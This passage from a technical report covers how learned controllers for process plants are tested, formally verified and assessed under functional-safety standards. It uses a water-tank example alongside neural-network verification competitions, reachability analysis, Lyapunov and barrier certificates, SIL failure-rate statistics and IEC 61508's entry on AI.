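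The filter assumes that sensor errors average zero, so it cannot correct for a constant offset. If the gauge suddenly starts reading 0.3 m low, the estimate moves toward the false reading every minute and is only 2.5 cm above it after ten minutes. The offset cannot be estimated as a second unknown on this tank, because the model predicts only changes in level. A tank at 1.3 m with a gauge that reads 0.3 m low gives the same readings, for the same flows, as a tank at 1.0 m with a correct gauge. Telling them apart requires another measurement, such as a switch at a known height.

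A residual test detects sudden differences between the measured change in level and the change that the model predicts. The same comparison can reveal a worn pump. With a healthy gauge, the one-minute residual has a standard deviation of about 0.03 m, so a sudden 0.3 m offset is ten times the standard deviation. The residual returns to normal after one minute even if the offset remains, so the alarm must stay on until someone investigates. The same test could have caught the 12 minutes of flat readings at Taum Sauk.

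Slow drift is much harder to catch. If a level gauge drifts by 1 cm in a month, the error is equivalent to 0.1 m³ of water, while about 26,000 m³ passes through the tank in that time. The flow meters would have to be accurate to 0.0004% to reveal the error. In practice, someone has to recalibrate the gauge or compare it with another.

Feedback also makes the fault harder to see. Within half an hour of a sudden 0.3 m offset, the policy brings the reading back to within about 1 cm of the target, and the screen looks normal. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites work on heating and cooling systems in which the control loop masked a fault or moved its symptoms to other measurements. It also argues that engineers need to ask whether a fault matters for the specific controller and its goal. For example, the tank's offset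 is harmless at a demand of 0.6 but causes an overflow when demand stops.

A residual test alone cannot show whether the gauge, the pump or a leak caused a reading to differ from the model's prediction. It is weakest against falsification, because someone who knows the model can send readings that match its predictions. To detect this, the owner needs a separate measurement that this person cannot alter.

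### Robust training and smoothness limits

Robust training prepares the policy for false readings instead of correcting them. In adversarial training, a second program learns to alter the readings, within a set limit, so that the policy fails, while the policy learns to succeed anyway. As with domain randomization, a tank policy trained against errors of up to 5 cm would not be prepared for an error of 30 cm.

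*RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, notes that adversarial training usually takes much more computation and may not protect against attacks absent from training. Defences can also make a policy perform considerably worse outside the setting they were designed for, and none yet works in every setting. Claims of robustness also need careful reading. *ARB4WM* (2026) cites research on image classifiers and similar models in which apparent robustness depended strongly on how it was tested.

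Designers can also limit L directly, by restricting the network's weights or penalizing steep responses. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) shows that such a limit can guarantee how a policy behaves under bounded observation noise. But good control sometimes requires a strong response, and *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that one limit for every situation can rule out the best policy. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) proves that smooth policies can come close to the best possible performance, but only if the process and the reward are also smooth, which excludes equipment that can only be on or off. Even when both are smooth, a policy may need to be steeper to get closer to the best performance.

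On the tank, a limit of L = 1 would rule out the steeper policy from domain randomization, which worked better with a worn pump. The limit would keep the error in the inflow to 0.3 m³ per minute, so the level could rise by at most 3 cm in the first minute, but it would not correct the offset, and the tank would still end up at 1.3 m.

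## Proving that a neural-network controller is safe

A limit on how steeply a policy can respond is a small example of a proof, and it covers every possible reading, whereas a test covers only the conditions that occurred during it. Researchers now have programs that prove much more about neural networks, but how useful a proof is to a plant's owner depends on what it proves.

| Claim about | Example on the tank | What it depends on |
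|---|---|---|
| The network alone | At every level from 0.7 to 1.3 m, the inflow it sets is within 0.05 m³ per minute of 1.6 − h | The controller runs the same network as the one in the proof |
| The closed loop | From a start between 0.9 and 1.1 m, the level stays in the safe set | The equation for h′ and the assumed range of demand are right |
| The real plant | The actual tank does not overflow | The pump, the gauge and the customers behave as the model assumes |

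Mathematics can settle the claims about the network and the closed loop. The claim about the real plant also needs measurements.

### Proofs about the network alone

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A tank policy with two such units could be

u = 0.6 + ReLU(1.0 − h) − ReLU(h − 1.0)

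Below 1.0 m only the first unit is active, and above 1.0 m only the second. In both cases the formula reduces to u = 1.6 − h. This is easy to see with two units, but not with 300.

One way to prove that a neural-network controller is safe is an exact search over the Combinations of active and inactive units. For each combination, the network is a linear formula, which a solver can check completely. Each unit can double the number of combinations, so 300 units give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoided listing every combination by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it could not otherwise finish the check.

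Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units in six layers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 of the properties and refuted the other 47 by finding an input that breaks them, so these programs are also useful for finding faults.

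The fastest programs rely on bound propagation, which calculates a range that the network's output cannot leave. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the tank network stays within 0.05 of 1.6 − h for levels from 0.7 to 1.3 m. The difference between the two is

(h − 1.0) + ReLU(1.0 − h) − ReLU(h − 1.0)

Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, finds the range of each term separately and adds the ranges. The first term lies between −0.3 and 0.3 and each ReLU between 0 and 0.3, so the difference lies between −0.6 and 0.6. These bounds are correct but useless, because the method treats the three terms as if each could have a different level.

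A better method encloses each unit between two straight lines. For z between −0.3 and 0.3,

0.5z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.15

When these lines replace the units, every term containing h cancels, and the difference lies between −0.15 and 0.15. This bound is four times tighter, but still not within 0.05. The program therefore splits the range of levels at 1.0 m, a step called branching, and bounds each half separately. Within each half, one unit is always active and the other always inactive, so the lines are exact and the difference is zero.

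The program that won the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching. It takes any property of the form F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, computes a linear lower bound on F, and checks whether the bound's lowest value is positive (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). If it is not, the program splits the box and tries again. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once.

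A network's size alone no longer rules out a proof about it. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although each property concerned changes to the pixels of one image. The competition also included networks closer to industrial use, which predict how to run a power grid at the lowest cost and have up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. The task was to prove that the predicted voltages, generator outputs and line flows do not break the grid's limits by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 cases and proved 62 of them. However, each proof covers only changes around one pattern of electricity demand. The benchmark's designers also adjusted the size of the changes and the tolerance according to whether a simple search could easily find a violation, so the success rate is weak evidence about grid networks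 in general.

The verification programs can have bugs too. Running the network on an input is enough to check whether it breaks a property, but a claim that no such input exists is harder to check. The judges penalized 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had no penalized results, even though its two developers had an AI model write the code over two months. Ladner and colleagues want future programs to output their proofs so that other software can check them.

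Many verification methods ignore the rounding done by the computer that runs the network, so a property that only just holds under exact arithmetic may fail in use. The competition allows for output differences of up to 0.0001 when it checks counterexamples. An error of that size would not matter to the tank's inflow, and an owner can usually avoid the problem by asking for a proof that the property holds with some margin.

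### Reachable sets

A proof about the network covers one decision at a time, but the tank's safety depends on a long series of decisions, each changing the level on which the next is based. Reachability analysis covers the whole control loop. It starts with a set of possible states and calculates a reachable set for each step, which contains every state the process could be in after that step. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the process is safe for the period the calculation covers.

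Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so programs compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. The larger set includes every unsafe state the process can reach, but it can also include unsafe states that the process would never reach.

Take a tank that starts between 0.9 and 1.1 m, with a demand that can take any value from 0.4 to 0.8 every minute. For the next level, plain interval arithmetic combines the highest level, the highest inflow and the lowest demand:

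1.1 + 0.1(0.7 − 0.4) = 1.13 m

But the policy sets an inflow of 0.7 only when the level is 0.9 m, so this combination is impossible. The calculation has lost the link between inflow and level. If w is the width of the range of levels, the range of inflows is equally wide and the range of demand adds 0.4, which gives

w′ = w + 0.1(w + 0.4) = 1.1w + 0.04

To keep the link, an engineer can put the policy into the tank's equation before working out any range. The equation becomes h′ = 0.9h + 0.16 − 0.1d, and the width follows

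w′ = 0.9w + 0.04

| Minute | Range from plain intervals (m) | True range (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.87 to 1.13 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.72 to 1.28 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 12 | 0.26 to 1.74 | 0.83 to 1.17 |
| 13 | 0.16 to 1.84 | 0.83 to 1.17 |

After 13 steps, plain intervals can no longer prove that the tank is safe, even though it is. The level stays between 0.8 and 1.2 m however long the tank runs, so the true width never exceeds 0.4 m.

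*Closing the Loop* (2026) calls the two approaches concrete and symbolic reachability. The symbolic kind carries a formula forward instead of a range. After two minutes, for instance, the tank's level is

0.81h₀ + 0.304 − 0.09d₀ − 0.1d₁

where h₀ is the starting level and d₀ and d₁ are the demands in the two minutes. The program works out a range only at the end, so each uncertain quantity has one value throughout. For a real network the formula is not exact, and the program uses linear upper and lower bounds instead. Early programs for closed loops often had large errors from oversized sets, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey.

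Suppose the proof about the network shows that the inflow stays within 0.05 of 1.6 − h for levels from 0.7 to 1.3 m. This error adds 0.01 m to the width every minute, so the width approaches 0.5 m instead of 0.4 m. The level stays between 0.75 and 1.25 m, inside the range where the network's behaviour is known, so the safety proof is complete.

A program can also split the starting set and analyse each piece separately. On the tank, this helps plain intervals very little. Even if the starting level is known to be exactly 1.0 m, they fail after 17 minutes, because demand is uncertain again every minute. Splitting also takes much more computation when there are many state variables, since cutting each of 12 variables into ten pieces would give a trillion boxes. This is one form of what *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the curse of dimensionality.

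FABRIC is designed to reduce this burden by also working backward from a set of final states to the states that could lead there. In the tank example, the policy shuts the inlet at any level above 1.6 m, and a demand of at least 0.4 then lowers the level by at least 4 cm a minute. The level could therefore be above 1.8 m at the end of a minute only if it was above 1.84 m at the start, which is already outside the safe set.

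### What closed-loop programs can prove

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, has a category for plants controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four programs performed on 12 tasks. The table shows some of the results.

| Simulated task | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | Programs that proved it | Run time |
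|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | 50 | 4 | 0.1 to 3 s |
| Steering a simple vehicle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | 3 | 7 to 11 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 2 | 2 and 7 min |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 4 | 2 to 33 s |
| Drone reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | 2 | 33 s and 58 min |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | 1, for a smaller starting set | 4 min |
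| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | None | |

The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, far fewer than networks that programs can analyse in isolation. Other features add to the difficulty besides the number of state variables. The docking spacecraft has only four, compared with the drone's 12, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on its distance from the target, and none of the programs could handle this for the full starting set. On the pole, frequent control steps make the oversized sets grow. The only program that succeeded had to shrink each variable's starting range to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original set.

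The choice of verification program also makes a large difference. For the drone, CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the result only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide.

The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. The robot's robust controller was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the ordinary controller. But robust training does not ensure that a controller is safe. In the double-pendulum task, the programs found that the controller labelled "more robust" violated its limit, though that limit was stricter than the one for the less robust controller.

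Sasaki and colleagues reused the previous year's tasks and found that the set of solved cases had hardly changed, though one program cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. More teams compete at proving properties of networks alone. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eleven teams entered VNN-COMP in 2026, up from eight the year before.

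None of the 12 closed-loop tasks is a process plant. A plant has more state variables, sometimes hundreds, and runs for months. Plants change slowly, which helps, because 500 control steps at one a minute cover more than eight hours. Many processes, like the tank, also settle by themselves or under simple control, which keeps the reachable sets from growing. Still, eight hours is a short time for a distillation column, and a plant owner would prefer a proof with no time limit.

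### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function gives such a proof for stability, meaning that the process returns to its target after a disturbance. It assigns each state x a number V(x), which works like a height above the bottom of a valley. If x* is the target state and x′ is the state one step after x, the function must satisfy

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state

V(x′) < V(x) for every state other than x*

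With demand constant at 0.6, the tank has the Lyapunov function V(h) = (h − 1.0)². The distance to the target shrinks by a tenth each minute, so V(h′) = 0.81V(h), a fall of 19% a minute. This equation covers all future time, so there is no need to calculate the level minute by minute.

The Lyapunov conditions usually hold only in part of the state space. If they hold wherever V(x) ≤ c, a process that starts in that region stays there and approaches the target. The proven region is often smaller than the region where the controller works. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a neural controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. The solver dReal confirmed the conditions for this system, which has three state variables, but the controller stabilized the ball from a larger region than the proof guaranteed.

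For a complicated process, finding V is the hard part, so researchers often train a second network to serve as V. A verification program looks for a state where V fails to decrease, and training continues with that state included until the program finds no more. V is zero at the target and cannot decrease further, so near the target even a slightly loose bound makes the check fail. Li and colleagues allowed a small tolerance for this, while the iron-ball study used a separate linear test close to the target.

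VNN-COMP includes Lyapunov conditions for a neural controller that flies a simplified drone, a problem with six inputs. Two programs settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and refuting 12, and no other program proved any. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the older methods have trouble with such problems because intervals often give meaningless bounds over large regions and exact solvers are too slow for large problems. The paper instead uses limits on the network's slope and curvature. Each calculation then takes slightly more computing, but there are far fewer boxes to check.

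*Hyperlyve* (2026) shows that checking a Lyapunov function built from a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. For problems of this kind, the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the problem's size, and there may be no method that avoids this. Large problems are not necessarily slow to solve, however, and *Hyperlyve* reports proofs for systems that other programs could not handle.

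### Barrier certificates

A stable process can still be unsafe, because it may leave the safe set on its way to the target. A process can also oscillate forever and remain safe. The tank with a gain of 10 and a one-minute delay is poorly controlled, since it keeps swinging 5 cm either side of the target, but it stays within the safe set.

A barrier certificate proves only that the process never leaves the safe set. It is a function B that satisfies

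B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every disturbance the designer allows for

The last condition means that no single step can take the process from a state where B is zero or negative to one where B is positive. Since B is positive in every unsafe state, the process can never reach one.

For the tank, B(h) can be |h − 1.0| − 0.8, which is zero or negative exactly when the level is in the safe set. Suppose a program has proved that, at every level in the safe set, the network's output is within 0.2 of 1.6 − h before the valve's limits apply. At 1.8 m the output is at most zero, so the inlet is shut and the level cannot rise. From any lower level in the safe set, the water can rise in one minute by at most a tenth of the distance to 1.8 m. At 0.2 m the inflow is at least 1.2, more than the maximum demand of 1.0, so the level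 rises. It also cannot fall below 0.2 m in one minute from any higher level. The tank therefore stays in the safe set forever, at any demand from 0 to 1.

This result is much stronger than the one from reachable sets, which covered only demand from 0.4 to 0.8 and a narrow range of starting levels. But it requires a proof about the network over the whole range from 0.2 to 1.8 m, including levels that were rare in training. If the network behaves badly at 0.3 m, the check will fail, and the engineer will find the problem before it causes harm.

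VNN-COMP's closest equivalent is a set of 12 cases based on control tasks with two to six state variables. In each case, a program must determine whether a trained certificate rules out all unsafe states and whether the process stays in the region the certificate marks as safe. Three programs settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. The designers supply two versions of each certificate, one with extra training, so the even split may mean that only the versions with extra training were valid. Either way, training can produce an invalid certificate, so a program must check each one before it can be relied on.

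Engineers can also use a barrier function while the plant is running, as part of a safety filter that corrects unsafe actions.

### Does the proof apply to the real plant?

The main objection to all closed-loop proofs is that they apply to equations that a real plant follows only approximately. In VNN-COMP's drone problem, even the drone is modelled by a neural network, trained to approximate the usual equations of flight. The conclusion of a correct proof about that loop might not hold for a real drone.

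Small changes in the assumptions can reverse a result. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum task, three programs modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and they proved that the pendulum meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, modelled continuous updates and found a violation. In another task, a system tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For one starting climb rate, the programs proved that the two aircraft stay far enough apart if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but they come too close if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

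Defenders of verification reply that engineers can bound the model's error and treat it as another disturbance in the proof. The barrier certificate for the tank already does this in part. Its allowance of 0.2 can cover errors in both the network and the gauge, for example 0.05 for the network and 0.15 m for the gauge. It cannot cover a gauge that reads 0.3 m low, and should not, because that fault makes the tank overflow when demand stops.

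The proof covers a smaller range of demand if it allows for a worn pump. If the pump delivers only a share k of the commanded flow, the inflow at 0.2 m may be as low as 1.2k, so the proof works only for demand up to that value. For a pump that delivers at least 80% of the commanded flow, the limit is 0.96, just below the peak demand of 1.0. At 70%, the limit is 0.84, so the proof no longer covers even a demand of 0.9.

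Some of this loss comes from caution. With a pump at 70%, an accurate gauge and a network that follows its formula exactly, a demand of 0.9 leaves the tank at 0.31 m, which is safe. The proof cannot include this case because it must allow for the worst pump, the worst gauge error and the worst network error at once. An owner who allows for more error gets a proof that covers fewer operating conditions. To cover those conditions again, the owner may have to accept a more cautious controller or buy a better gauge.

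The published benchmarks are of little use for judging how much difficulty model error adds, because they include so little of it. Of the 12 ARCH-COMP tasks, only the simple vehicle has an explicit error term in its equations of motion, and that term never exceeds 0.0001. JuliaReach treated it as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes while the vehicle moves.

The proof's limit on the error also has to be true, and no verification program can check that. At Taum Sauk, the reservoir sensors were eventually reading about 1.3 m low, so a proof that allowed for an error of 0.3 m would not have applied on the day the reservoir overflowed. At the Darmstadt heating network, the simulator's gas and electricity totals were within 6% of the measured values over two days. That figure doesn't provide the limit a proof would need, which must hold at every step, because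 errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a two-day total. How much operating data would justify such a limit is a statistical question.

Retraining is less of a problem for proofs than for tests, because a program can repeat the check on the new network in seconds to hours. The owner would still need to confirm that the limits on the model's error hold.

In some designs, the owner can prove safety without analysing the network. Suppose the network only writes setpoints, the PLC accepts only those from 0.8 to 1.2 m, and a proportional loop with a gain of 1 moves the valve, so that u = 0.6 + (setpoint − h). For any sequence of accepted setpoints and any demand from 0 to 1, a level that starts between 0.4 and 1.8 m stays in that range. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic and remains valid however often the owner retrains the network. It assumes that the pump works and the gauge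 is accurate, and it leaves no margin at the top of the range.

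## Test evidence, safety integrity levels and the standards

An owner who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can run it and count its failures. Unlike a proof, this evidence covers the real pumps, gauges and customers. But a plant can tolerate dangerous failures only if they are very rare, and a few years without one provide little evidence that they are that rare.

### Safety integrity levels

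IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. It grades each function with a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text (Lundteigen, 2026), gives the permitted range for each level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function works continuously or often | Chance of failing when needed, if the function rarely has to act |
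|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

"Rarely" means less than once a year on average. A shutdown valve on the tank that acts this rarely and fails one time in 200 meets SIL 2. Some industries avoid SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

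### What a clean run supports

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through n hours without one is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

If λ is 3/n, this comes to e⁻³, or just under 5%. n hours without a failure would therefore happen less than one time in 20 if the true rate were 3/n or higher. Such a run supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the rate is below about 3/n. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the owner needs over 50% more operating hours to support the same claim.

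| Operation without a dangerous failure | Highest rate per hour still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 in 8 |
| 840 hours, the first autonomous run at Yokkaichi | 3.6 in 1,000 |
| 1 year | 3.4 in 10,000 |
| 4 years | 8.6 in 100,000 |
| 34 years | 1 in 100,000, the SIL 1 ceiling |
| 342 years | 1 in a million, the SIL 2 ceiling |

Yokkaichi's four years of routine production are therefore too short to support even a SIL 1 claim, and that figure counts maintenance shutdowns as operating time. The controller's true failure rate may be far lower than can be established from this record.

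Separate protection backs up the ENEOS controller at Yokkaichi, so the controller is not a safety function and does not need a safety integrity level (SIL). Lundteigen explains that functional-safety standards cover a control function only when safety depends on it, as it does in many machines.

The key measure for basic control is how often it forces the protection system to act. Four years without a dangerous failure support a rate below 0.75 dangerous failures a year. If the tank has a shutdown valve that fails one time in 200, the tank should overflow less than once in 267 years. An owner who could accept one overflow in 200 years would have enough evidence after three years without a dangerous failure. These overflow estimates hold only if the shutdown valve has its own level sensor, which the alarms at Buncefield did not.

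These calculations assume that the controller, the plant and the operating conditions stay the same. Four years of running the tank with a healthy pump would provide no evidence of how the controller performs with a worn one. Retraining restarts the count, so a policy that the owner replaces every year never has more than a year of evidence. Each network that the Trane system retrained daily had at most the 24 hours in the table's first row. Yokogawa may also have changed the Yokkaichi model in 2022, in which case the 840 hours and the later years belong to different controllers.

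Manufacturers of ordinary equipment can pool evidence, since 342 identical pumps produce 342 years of operation in one year. This works less well for learned controllers that engineers train separately for each plant. The policies at Yokkaichi and Fadhili share an algorithm, but a year without incident at one plant is only weak evidence that the other plant's policy is safe.

Functions that rarely have to act are easier to test, because engineers can stage emergencies. By the same 3/n rule, 300 successful staged shutdowns support the SIL 2 ceiling of one failure in 100, if the staged emergencies resemble real ones.

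### The 1993 argument about ultra-reliable software

Two papers published in 1993 made the limits of testing widely known. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software that may fail at most about once in a billion hours. Testing to that standard would take about 342,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. They also rejected a proposed shortcut in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. The reliability of the vote depends on the versions failing independently, which nobody can test at such low failure rates.

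Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how confident an observer should be after a clean run. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, so that every rate seems equally plausible, the chance that a program with t clean hours survives another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A controller that has run for four years without a failure has, on that evidence alone, a 50% chance of running for another four without one. An engineer who has reviewed the controller's design can reasonably be more confident than that, but most of that confidence comes from the review.

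Neither argument depends on neural networks. They apply just as well to the program in a conventional PLC.

### Faster tests

Supporters of testing reply that a simulator can run much faster than a plant. If it simulated a million minutes of the tank each second, it would cover 342 years in three minutes. NASA has tested learned flight controls on real aircraft, including a modified F-15 fighter. Ladkin (2024, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*) quotes researchers who describe very large numbers of randomized simulations as the usual way to check such controllers.

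However, a longer simulation cannot reveal a fault that the simulator leaves out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tank's simulator omits a fault that makes the real tank overflow once a year. One overflow a year is about 1.1 in 10,000 per hour. The expected rate is therefore at least 1.1 in a million per hour, just above the SIL 2 ceiling, however long the simulation runs. A 1% chance of a serious omission is optimistic, given how poorly the calibrated simulator at Darmstadt predicted the real network's costs.

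Rare-event sampling makes a simulation spend more of its time on dangerous conditions and then corrects for having done so. Say the tank drains only on a day when the pump is worn and peak demand also lasts more than 42 minutes. If 1% of days have a worn pump and 0.1% have such a peak, and the two are unrelated, the tank drains on one day in 100,000. An ordinary simulation would need about 300,000 days for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If engineers instead simulate a worn pump on half the days and a long peak on half, a quarter of the days end with a drained tank. Each such day counts with a weight of

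(0.01 / 0.5) × (0.001 / 0.5) = 0.00004

and a quarter of 0.00004 is again one in 100,000. A few dozen simulated days are enough for a rough estimate.

The estimate assumes that the 1% and 0.1% figures are correct and that the two conditions are unrelated. If the pump were worn during every long peak, perhaps because both occur in hot summers, the tank would drain 100 times more often than estimated. The method also misses leaks and stuck gauges unless somebody includes them.

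Conformal prediction needs fewer assumptions. It uses past cases to calculate a margin that a new case will exceed with no more than a chosen probability. For example, an engineer could record the largest error in the predicted tank level on each of 99 days. The next day's largest error has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th smallest of those values. This holds for any distribution of errors, provided that the 100 daily values were equally likely to occur in any order. A guarantee of one in a million would still take 999,999 past cases.

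### What DEPLOY-RL certifies

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal prediction with a search for the conditions under which a policy begins to fail. The user first defines a "contract", a mix of 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions. On a simulated papermaking process, the stresses are sensor noise, delay and drift. The program runs the policy under chosen conditions and scores each run on how often the policy breaks its limits, how bad the worst outcomes are and how long recovery takes. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

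The program picks its next test from conditions close to the border between passing and failing, favouring those whose result is uncertain and those that are likely under the contract. This took 152 simulated runs, compared with 280 and 320 for two other methods. A small network then estimates the risk that the policy is unsafe, meaning that it fails in more than 5% of the contract's conditions. Conformal prediction adds a margin based on 500 other policies. The program then recommends deploying the policy, rejecting it or abstaining. If it abstains, a PID or MPC controller runs the process.

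In theory, the chance that the program approves an unsafe policy is at most 10%. Jang and colleagues report that 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe, against 8.6% with the best alternative. The figure averages results from the papermaking simulator and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. When conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of unsafe policies rose to 19.4%, though regular recalibration brought it down to 9.2%.

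These percentages describe a much weaker guarantee than a SIL. A papermaking run lasts eight hours, so a policy that fails in 5% of runs fails about once in 160 hours and still counts as safe. The limits in this simulation concern the paper's weight and moisture, so a failure would usually mean bad paper, not an accident. DEPLOY-RL could help an owner decide which policies to try on the plant, where they would still need conventional protection.

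Even the 10% guarantee applies only to a policy drawn from the same pool as the 500 used for calibration, a condition that many owners would break. Jang and colleagues list biased selection of policies as a violation. An owner who trains many policies and submits only the one with the best simulated savings has made a biased selection.

### What the standards ask of software

ABB sells a safety controller that engineers can program for functions up to SIL 3, although no manufacturer tests one for 342 years. This is possible because IEC 61508 treats random and systematic failures differently. Hardware fails at random as parts wear out, and engineers can calculate how often from failure records. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and will recur under the same conditions until somebody changes the design or procedure. Software failures are systematic, so the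 standard relies mainly on rules for how engineers specify, write and check the program, with stricter requirements at higher integrity levels.

Manufacturers are the main users of IEC 61508. Plant owners and engineering companies use IEC 61511, the version for process plants, to build safety systems from products that already have a certificate or a documented record of use. A network trained for one plant does not fit this division well, because it is new software with neither a certificate nor a record of use.

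Software development under IEC 61508 starts with written safety requirements, which engineers break down into an architecture, modules and code. They then test each step against its own specification. Every requirement must be traceable forward to the code and tests that cover it, and back to the hazard that made it necessary. On the tank, the requirement "shut the inlet at 1.7 m" leads to a level sensor, a comparison in the program, an output to the valve and a test at 1.7 m. If a reviewer asks why the comparison is there, the engineer can point to the overflow hazard.

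No line of code in a trained network contains the 1.7 m limit, and its designer may have expressed the requirement only as a penalty in the reward. Lundteigen lists four properties that the standard calls for in software and that are difficult to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. The standard also discourages programming features that make code hard to check, such as pointers and recursion. The code that runs a network is short and simple, so it can satisfy every such rule, but the network can still be impossible to review because its behaviour comes from the weights.

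Lundteigen recalls similar objections to PLCs and distributed control systems when they arrived in the 1980s. Many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems, because relay circuits were easier to understand, software faults could stay hidden for years, and programs were too easy to change. Industry responded with new development methods, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. Learned models may take the same path, but the comparison is imperfect because a PLC program implements a written requirement, while companies often turn to machine learning because nobody can write the rule.

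### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

Lundteigen writes that the current 2010 edition does not permit AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes AI as previously forbidden in the industries that the standard covers. The standard's entry on AI is narrower than either statement suggests. It appears in part 3, in a table of techniques for designing software architecture, and reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction".

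IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, makes no recommendation about this technique at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker, the 2010 edition gives the same grades. "Not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, but a developer may still use it with a justification.

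The entry's title also refers to fault correction, which is only one use of AI. Analog Devices reads the entry as guidance on AI in general, but also quotes a passage from part 7 that is favourable to AI that supports supervision in a separate channel. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) limits part 3 to software that forms part of a safety-related system or is used to develop one, so part 3 does not cover a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which has separate protection.

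However, the practical result for safety functions is close to a ban. A developer who could justify ignoring the entry would still have to meet the requirements for specification, review and traceability. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems* (Perez Cerrolaza, 2023) describes the same difficulties, including models that nobody can analyse and specifications that nobody can show to be complete.

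The railway software standard has a similar table. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment, would clarify that the table is mainly for the architecture of safety-related functions and give examples of AI in work that is not safety-critical.

In January 2024, an ISO and IEC report on AI and functional safety listed the entry in IEC 61508-3 as under review for future editions. Lundteigen's text, revised in July 2026, still treats the 2010 edition as current. Developers therefore work with an entry that has barely changed since 1997, long before deep learning became common.

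### The usage levels and classes of TR 5469

The ISO/IEC report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, contains only guidance, so nobody has to comply with it. Ladkin points out, however, that courts may still treat such documents as a guide to good professional practice. The report gives an example of a classification that starts with how the AI could affect a safety function.

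| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to shut the inlet to prevent an overflow |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network checks the shutdown system's sensor for faults |
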